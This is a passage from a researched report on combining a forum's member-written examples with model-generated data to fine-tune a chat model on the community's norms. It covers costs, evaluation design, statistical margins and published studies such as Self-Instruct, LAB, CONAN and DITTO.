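The two strategies cost nearly the same for a forum that has no rules or examples written yet and checks all of its data. Rule-expanded data is much cheaper if the rules already exist, and cheaper still if nobody checks it. Both also need an engineer and some computing time, though training a small model on so little data should cost little.

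An example written by a forum member costs $8.33, while a generated example that members have reviewed costs about 87 cents. A hand-written example therefore has to be worth nearly ten reviewed ones to justify its price. By Ashok and May's medians, it would be worth more than that on ROPES, WANLI and FairyTaleQA, and much less on FEVER. Without the review, a generated example costs about 4 cents, so $8.33 buys about 208, which is more than it took to match one human example on any of the four datasets. On price alone, the forum would do best to skip the review, but it would then know least about what its model was learning.

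No one has measured how many generated examples it takes to match one human-written example when teaching a model norms. The number probably differs from rule to rule. Another 200 generated replies might be enough to teach a ban on advertising but almost useless for teaching a sense of humour.

If the writers are volunteers, the forum uses their time and goodwill rather than money, and the dollar figures are useful only for comparison. Some members who would happily write 15 replies about their own lives would give up after an evening of marking generated replies.

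### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts every version from the same chat model and includes one version with no fine-tuning. The forum could compare four versions.

| Version | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | The 12 rules and a dozen members' examples in its prompt, with no training |
| Members' examples | The 300 hand-written examples |
| Same cost | About 2,860 reviewed rule-expanded examples, which also cost $2,500 |
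| Same prompts | 300 generated replies to the members' own prompts, cut to a similar length |

Comparing the members' version with the version of the same cost shows the forum how best to spend its money. It doesn't show what caused the result, because the two versions differ in their situations, replies and size. The version with the same prompts differs from the members' version only in who wrote the replies, and it uses about the same number of tokens. If it did as well as the members' version, that would suggest that the members' main contribution was thinking of the right situations, and the forum could ask them for prompts and have a model write the replies.

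All four versions should have the 12 rules in their prompts during the test, since a forum can still give the rules to a model it has trained. Otherwise the prompt-only version would have an advantage unrelated to training.

Scores can also vary by chance between training runs. Ashok and May's three CoQA runs all used 5,000 examples, 125 of them human-written, but scored 42.8, 41.9 and 30.4. The engineer should train each version at least three times and take replies from all the copies.

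The best source of held-out cases is real posts made after the training data was finished, used with the posters' permission and with names and identifying details removed. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda build cases from rules instead. They split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then generate conversations that put pressure on each. This method is good at finding violations, but cases built from the forum's rules would never test whether the model asks before advising, so they would favour rule-expanded data. Cases that the example writers made up would also be biased, in favour of the examples. To test a rule that seldom comes up, a forum can add some constructed cases and report those results separately.

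Members should rate the replies in random order, without knowing which version wrote them, and the people who wrote the training examples should not take part. Each reply needs several raters. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), one person could call a generated conversation an excellent example while another from the same culture called it impossible for that culture. One rater said they could speak only for their own region. CARE's native speakers agreed much more closely, so the amount of disagreement evidently depends on the task, and the forum should publish how much its own raters disagree.

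Members may never see the hardest cases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) trained a model on each of two sets of principles and collected 200 responses to provocative prompts. Because some of the prompts were so toxic, the researchers analysed the responses themselves instead of showing them to survey participants. That was considerate, but it meant that nobody outside the research team judged the results. The forum can let raters skip cases and record how often each one is skipped, so that missing ratings for posts about suicide or bereavement are at least visible.

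**The number of cases.** If members approve 80 of 100 replies from one version, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 points either way. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. Having three members rate each reply makes the verdict on that reply more reliable, but it does not turn 100 situations into 300.

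Comparing versions on the same cases reduces the margin of error a little. Suppose members approve 80 of 100 replies from one version and 70 of 100 from another, and the verdicts differ on only 20 cases, with 15 favouring the first version and five the second. The 10-point difference then has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the first version is probably better, though perhaps by very little. A 5-point difference would be very weak evidence that either version is better.

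With 100 cases, four versions and three raters who spend a minute on each reply, the ratings take 20 hours and cost $500. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases and raises the cost to $2,000, nearly as much as writing the 300 examples. Most forums would have to settle for the smaller test, which can only show which strategy is better when the difference is large.

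## How can members' examples and generated data be combined?

A forum can combine the two strategies in several ways. Its members can write examples for a generator model to imitate, correct drafts written by a model, approve rules a model has inferred from their examples, or supply the preferred response in each preference pair. Researchers have tested each of these designs separately, mostly on general instructions, replies to hate speech and emails. Nobody appears to have tested them together on a community's norms.

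### Members write a few examples and a model multiplies them

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked answer. To get new tasks, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that the model had generated earlier. The program kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the pool. GPT-3 then wrote the answers. This process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each one written by a person.

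Fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on human-written data. But when one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 58 percent had an acceptable answer. The training probably worked anyway because GPT-3 could barely follow instructions before, and even wrong answers showed it the format. A forum starts with a model that already follows instructions, so wrong answers would mostly teach it to break the forum's norms.

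Wang and colleagues also expected the method to help most with tasks that are common in pretraining text and to be brittle with unusual ones. Asking before advising is probably uncommon in that text.

The generator is more likely to fall back on its usual manner when seed examples are selected at random. If the eight examples in a prompt include two about funerals, a joke and a question about fridges, they have little in common for it to imitate. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and proposes a taxonomy instead, a tree of subjects that branches into ever narrower tasks. Each of the narrowest tasks has one to three handwritten examples, and the generator sees examples of only one task at a time. It writes questions, removes unsuitable ones, answers the rest and scores its own answers. Anyone can add a task by writing a few examples, and InstructLab,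 an open-source project that IBM and Red Hat launched in 2024, invited outside contributors to do so.

Sudalairaj and colleagues generated 1.2 million samples with Mixtral, an open model, and used them to train two smaller models. The table compares each one with the model that did best in conversation among the others built on the same pretrained model.

| Model | Conversation (out of 10) | General knowledge (%) | School mathematics (%) |
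|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained with LAB | 7.23 | 58.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, best rival | 7.20 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with LAB | 7.66 | 64.9 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B, best rival | 7.34 | 61.1 | 34.0 |

The researchers used the same conversation test to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the lead of 0.03 means very little. More importantly for a forum, all these tests measure general ability, not whether the people who wrote the examples would recognise their own way of answering in the model.

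There is some reason to doubt it, because the scoring instructions reserve the top mark for a "comprehensive and detailed explanation" and give a lower mark to a correct but brief answer. The reply about the sister would lose marks for being short, which is partly why members like it. A forum that borrows this pipeline would have to rewrite the scoring instructions and include some of its members' replies as examples of a top answer.

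*REFINE-AF* (2025) later used the same 175 seed examples with small open models and automated feedback. It took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions. At that rate, the thousand or so a forum might want would take a little over a day.

Another variant keeps the human answer and has the model write only the prompt. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) trains a model on seed examples to predict the instruction from the answer. The model then proposes instructions for passages of ordinary web text, and a further step selects the best pairs. A forum could apply this to its archive by having a model write a new message that a member's old reply could be answering. The training data would keep the member's wording without exposing the person who originally asked. The forum would still need the replier's consent, and someone would have to check that the new message fits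 the reply.

### A model drafts and people correct

Some non-governmental organisations train staff and volunteers to answer hateful messages online with facts and arguments instead of abuse. Researchers call these answers counter-narratives. Like a forum, these organisations have guidelines on tone and experienced people who can tell a good answer from one that only follows the guidelines.

For *CONAN* (2019), trained staff wrote up to five answers to each hateful message. To save staff time, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the staff's work and had it produce 2,700 new pairs of message and answer (*Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, 2020). Five staff members approved, edited or discarded these drafts. In some versions of the experiment, two non-experts or an automatic classifier filtered the drafts first.

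| What the staff received | Staff time per usable answer | Non-experts' time per usable answer | Drafts the staff kept | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 480 seconds | None | – | 2.7 |
| Unfiltered drafts | 76 seconds | None | 45% | 3.6 |
| Drafts that both non-experts thought at least fixable | 72 seconds | 398 seconds | 54% | 4.3 |
| Drafts that a classifier passed | 68 seconds | None | 63% | 4.5 |
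| Drafts that both non-experts thought good | 49 seconds | 976 seconds | 72% | 5.7 |

A higher repetition score means that more word sequences recur. The figures for non-experts are the published 215 and 703 seconds per filtered draft, divided by the share of those drafts that the staff kept. The 480 seconds for writing without drafts comes from the earlier data collection, so the comparison is rough.

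Staff corrected unfiltered drafts in about a sixth of the time they took to write answers from scratch. The strictest human filter saved staff the most time, but it brought the total human time to about 1,025 seconds per answer, more than twice as much as writing from scratch. It also left a high proportion of generic answers, such as "This is not true", because two people agree more easily on a bland answer than on a distinctive one. A forum that keeps only the replies that several members rate highly may similarly lose jokes and blunt remarks.

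The staff generally made small edits and threw away drafts that needed more. At a sixth of the forum's 20 minutes, each example would take a little over three minutes, but only if a model's drafts are as close to acceptable as these were. Correcting a draft also tends to preserve its structure, so a member who crosses out "journey" and adds "flares" may leave all five sleep tips in place.

Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, repeated the cycle to study its effects over several rounds. Twenty experts from two organisations wrote 880 pairs in about a month. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these pairs and used it to generate new ones. Reviewers corrected or discarded the new pairs, and the researchers then retrained GPT-2 from scratch on everything collected so far. The reviewers were three interns whom the researchers had trained for two weeks,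 so the organisations' own people did not do the correcting.

| Round | Drafts discarded | Editing effort | Novelty | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 0.44 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 64.1% | 0.41 | 0.79 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 47.3% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 39.0% | 0.27 | 0.74 | 8.0 |

Editing effort here measures how much of an accepted pair the reviewers changed, and novelty measures how much its vocabulary differs from that of earlier rounds. The reviewers' work became easier, but the data became more repetitive. The drafts they accepted unchanged were mostly short and stereotyped. By the fourth round, more than half the pairs were about Muslims, and the shares about Jewish people, migrants and disabled people had shrunk. Reviewers were told to edit as little as possible, and the share of words they introduced for the first time fell from 10 to 3 percent.

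A falling discard rate is an unreliable sign of progress. The model may have improved, but it may also have started repeating a few safe answers, or the three people who read its drafts for 18 weeks may have become more lenient.

Fanton and colleagues then tried four ways to restore variety, including adding labels for the target group and supplying hateful messages from an outside collection. When they combined the methods, reviewers discarded only 30 percent of drafts and the repetition score fell to 5.6, but the remaining drafts needed more editing. A forum could use last month's posts in place of the outside collection. Starting each round with new situations from real people keeps the generator from drifting towards the few it produces most readily.

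### Rules that a model infers and members approve

Tacit norms are hard to write down because members don't notice them. A model that compares members' replies with other replies might. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with pairs of texts in which somebody has marked the better one, and look for a short list of principles that would let a language model make the same choices:

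$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here *c* is the list of principles, *p*ₒ the original choices, *p*_M(*c*) the choices model *M* makes when given the list, and *n* the maximum number of principles allowed. The method has five steps.

1. A model reads each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
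3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The program discards principles that predict the choices badly or apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs, then ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

Existing models match most people's ordinary preferences, so the researchers also tested the method on preferences they had reversed. Without any principles, GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed choices. With principles inferred from 65 pairs, it matched 66 percent of choices in new pairs. Using 324 pairs gave a similar result, 61 percent.

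This is encouraging for a forum whose norms conflict with a chat model's usual behavior, because the forum could easily produce 65 pairs. But a third of the choices were still wrong. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same list, although Claude models used it fairly well, so the model that expands the rules has to be able to follow unfamiliar ones.

The method also inferred principles that favoured concise answers for one group of people and principles that often favoured more detail for another. Neither list predicted the other group's choices well. The lists came from only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers had too little data to test them on new pairs.

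To apply the method, the forum would have an ordinary chatbot answer the prompts in its members' examples and mark the member's reply as the better one in each pair. The model might then generate the principle "choose the reply that asks whether advice is welcome", but also "choose the shorter reply" or "choose the reply that mentions a relative". All three could fit these pairs equally well, and Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can fit people's choices without being the reason for them.

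Members therefore need to approve the list, and they should look at what the filter removed. With 200 pairs, the 10 percent limit drops any principle that applies to fewer than 20 pairs, which would include almost any principle about bereavement. The engineer can lower the limit or ask for principles separately for each topic.

Once members have approved the new rules, the generator can produce training examples from them, as it does from the original 12. The members' replies should stay in its prompt, because a list of principles leaves out most of what makes a reply sound like the forum.

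### Members' replies as the better half of a pair

The same pairs can train the model directly as preference pairs, with the member's reply marked as better than the model's own. As the model improves, it can answer the prompts again to produce harder comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model what to write, but these pairs also show it which of its own habits to drop.

DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), builds on this idea and needs only a few demonstrations. In a user study, participants specified email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, wrote example emails, and then compared emails generated by five methods.

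| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Instructions that participants wrote and refined themselves | 46.9% |
| No demonstrations or special instructions | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The results also include a small comparison of rules with examples. People who could revise their own instructions as they went got results no better, and possibly slightly worse, than those from putting their demonstrations in the prompt.

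Whether this carries over to a forum depends on how much a group resembles one person. Each participant had a single style and judged the results personally, whereas the forum has perhaps 20 writers, who disagree about when to joke. The forum's norms also cover both what people should say and how they should say it.

The pairs could also teach the wrong difference. If every member's reply is short and slangy and every model reply is long and smooth, the model will most easily learn to be short and use slang. It might end up writing "Flares, eh? Have a moan" to somebody whose mother has died. Members can guard against this by writing a few pairs in which both replies sound like the forum but only one follows the norm. For instance, they could replace the last two sentences of the reply about the sister with unrequested advice.

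### How much human data, in what order and how often

*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the closest evidence on mixing human-written and generated data, because its data concerns social norms. People familiar with Chinese culture wrote 512 conversations in which someone follows or violates a norm about, say, requests or thanks, and ChatGPT generated another 8,746. The researchers trained two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 300 of the human-written conversations, on all the generated ones, or on both, and tested them on other human-written conversations. The scores combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.

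| Training data | Which norm applies: BERT | Which norm applies: RoBERTa | How serious a violation is: BERT | How serious a violation is: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 human conversations | 51.4 | 51.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| 8,746 generated conversations | 27.9 | 39.6 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| Both | 59.7 | 60.6 | 70.9 | 78.3 |

Generated data did worst when used alone, but adding it to human data usually helped, even though human conversations made up only about 3 percent of the mixture. This agrees with the finding that adding as few as 125 human examples can noticeably improve a generated dataset for factual questions.

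The gain in identifying norms came entirely from recall, the share of real cases that a classifier finds. For BERT, recall rose from 49 to 83 percent, while precision, the share of its answers that are right, fell from 54 to 47 percent. A chat model may behave differently from a classifier, but a forum should still check whether its model has started applying a rule where it isn't wanted, as well as in more of the cases that call for it.

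The proportion of human data depends on how often the training program repeats it. If there are *H* members' examples, *G* generated ones, and each member's example appears *r* times per pass, members wrote this share of what the model trains on:

$$\frac{rH}{rH + G}$$

With 200 members' examples and 700 generated ones, members' examples make up 22 percent of the training data if every example appears once, and 46 percent if members' examples appear three times. But over three passes the model would then see each member's example nine times, which raises the risk that it memorises details such as a mention of a brother. A member's example also influences the model through any generated examples modelled on it. Generating fewer examples raises the members' share without repetition, so it is safer to try first.

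There is less evidence about the order of training data. Sudalairaj and colleagues trained first on knowledge and basic skills, then on tasks that combine them, and report that this order gave significantly better benchmark results. In the later phase they replayed data from the earlier one to keep the model from forgetting it. Their finding fits the results on midtraining, where documents about a specification came before demonstrations, but neither experiment compares putting human examples at the end with mixing them in.

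Later training usually has more influence on a model's manner, which is a reason to finish with members' examples. But a final phase on only 200 examples could weaken rules that few of those examples show, as happened with the rules of the invented programming language. A forum could include some generated examples of those rules in the last phase and compare the result with a model trained on both kinds of data mixed together. The comparison requires one extra training run and an hour or two of reading.

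### Who can reject a generated reply

In LAB, the model that writes the answers also filters them. In *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had people decide what to keep at every stage. They started with 50 norms of Chinese conversation from an expert guide and used ChatGPT to generate more, along with American counterparts. Annotators with at least ten years' experience of the culture corrected or removed norms they thought were wrong, leaving 133 Chinese and 134 American ones. ChatGPT then generated settings, expanded them into situations and wrote 4,231 conversations. The researchers removed situations that no longer matched the norm before releasing the dataset.

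Annotators judged 92.5 percent of a sample of the Chinese conversations and 86.5 percent of the English ones faithful to their norm. ChatGPT was much worse at judging than at writing. When it labelled a turn as a violation, it was right only 54 percent of the time in Chinese and 51 percent in English, often because it flagged a harmless remark that led up to the violation. Newer models probably do better, but these errors are another reason for members to read some of the replies that a judge model rejects.

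On a forum, the regulars would do this work and would also have to decide how a veto works. If a reply needs several members to be enthusiastic about it, the results will be bland, as the counter-narratives were. It may be better to accept a reply when one member approves it, but let any member object that it breaks a norm if they give a reason. Three or four others would then decide whether to remove it. Newcomers should be able to object too.

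### A combined design for the forum

Suppose the forum has 12 rules and 300 examples written by members. It uses 200 of the examples for training and as seeds for the generator, and holds out the other 100 for testing. It keeps different versions of one idea on the same side of the split. It also never gives the generator the held-out examples, because the generator would write variants of them and training on those variants would make the test too easy.

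Members will use 60 of the 100 held-out cases to find out where the model fails. Once they have written new training examples in response, those 60 can no longer give an unbiased result, so the other 40 are reserved for the final test.

To find missing rules, the engineer pairs the 200 examples with an ordinary chatbot's replies and has a model infer principles from the differences. Twelve members spend an hour reviewing the list. They approve "ask whether advice is welcome before giving any" as a thirteenth rule, add the part about blame to the rule on attitude, and reject the rest.

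For each rule, the generator receives the rule, the reason for it, three member replies that illustrate it, and a list of situations from last month's posts. It writes 80 examples per rule, including some where the rule doesn't apply. That makes 1,040 examples, which cost about $42 at SpecAlign's prices. Suppose 780 of them, or 60 per rule, remain after the program removes near-duplicates and obvious failures.

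Members read 20 examples for each rule, except the rule about attitude, where they read all 60 because a subtle error does the most damage there. If a share *p* of a rule's examples is bad, the chance that a sample of 20 contains none is roughly (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is 14 percent. A clean sample makes it unlikely that more than about one in seven is bad, but it can't rule out the 2 percent of contrary examples that undid the trading charter. The review covers 300 examples and takes ten hours at two minutes each.

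If three or more of the 20 are bad, members look for the common cause, change the rule or the seed examples, and generate that rule's set again. Deleting only the bad ones would leave the other 40 unchanged. Suppose 700 generated examples remain after this.

Training starts with two passes over all 900 examples. A final pass uses the 200 members' examples and 100 generated ones, chosen for rules that members' examples rarely cover. The model therefore trains on each example written by members three times, and these make up 29 percent of the training examples across all passes. With batches of 16, training takes about 131 updates.

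**Writing new examples where the model fails.** Three members read the model's replies to the 60 cases, which takes them three hours in total. Suppose 15 replies are wrong. In six, the model gives advice without asking, in five it corrects somebody who said nothing wrong, and in four it responds badly to a person who is stopping treatment. The last four probably reflect a gap in the examples, since most chat models urge people to see their doctor by default. The five corrections may come from too many examples of the rule about attitude, and removing some could fix them.

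Members then write 30 new examples of these kinds of situation without reusing the 15 cases. They write the reply from scratch when the tone was wrong, and correct the model's draft when only a detail was wrong. If members agree that the model's reply to a new prompt is worse than the member's, the two replies also form a preference pair. The engineer then starts again from the original chat model and trains it on the enlarged set, as Fanton and colleagues did in every round, so that mistakes from the first version don't carry over.

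Finally, three members read the replies to the 40 untouched cases. If they approve 80 percent, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, which is small enough to identify a bad model.

| Work after the rules are agreed | Members' hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the 300 examples | 100 | $2,500 |
| Approving inferred rules | 12 | $300 |
| Generating 1,040 examples | None | $42 |
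| Reviewing 300 of them | 10 | $250 |
| Reading replies to the 60 cases | 3 | $75 |
| Writing 30 new examples | 10 | $250 |
| Reading replies to the final 40 cases | 2 | $50 |
| Total | 137 | $3,467 |

Writing the original examples takes almost three-quarters of the hours. A forum with less time could begin with 100 examples, use 60 as seeds and 40 to find failures, and write the rest only after seeing what the model gets wrong. It would need new cases for a final test, but its volunteers would spend less time writing replies the model could already have written.

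The forum can repeat the cycle, each time using new situations from recent posts. It should stop when the new examples no longer reduce the number of failures, or when members start to recognise the model's replies by their stock phrases.
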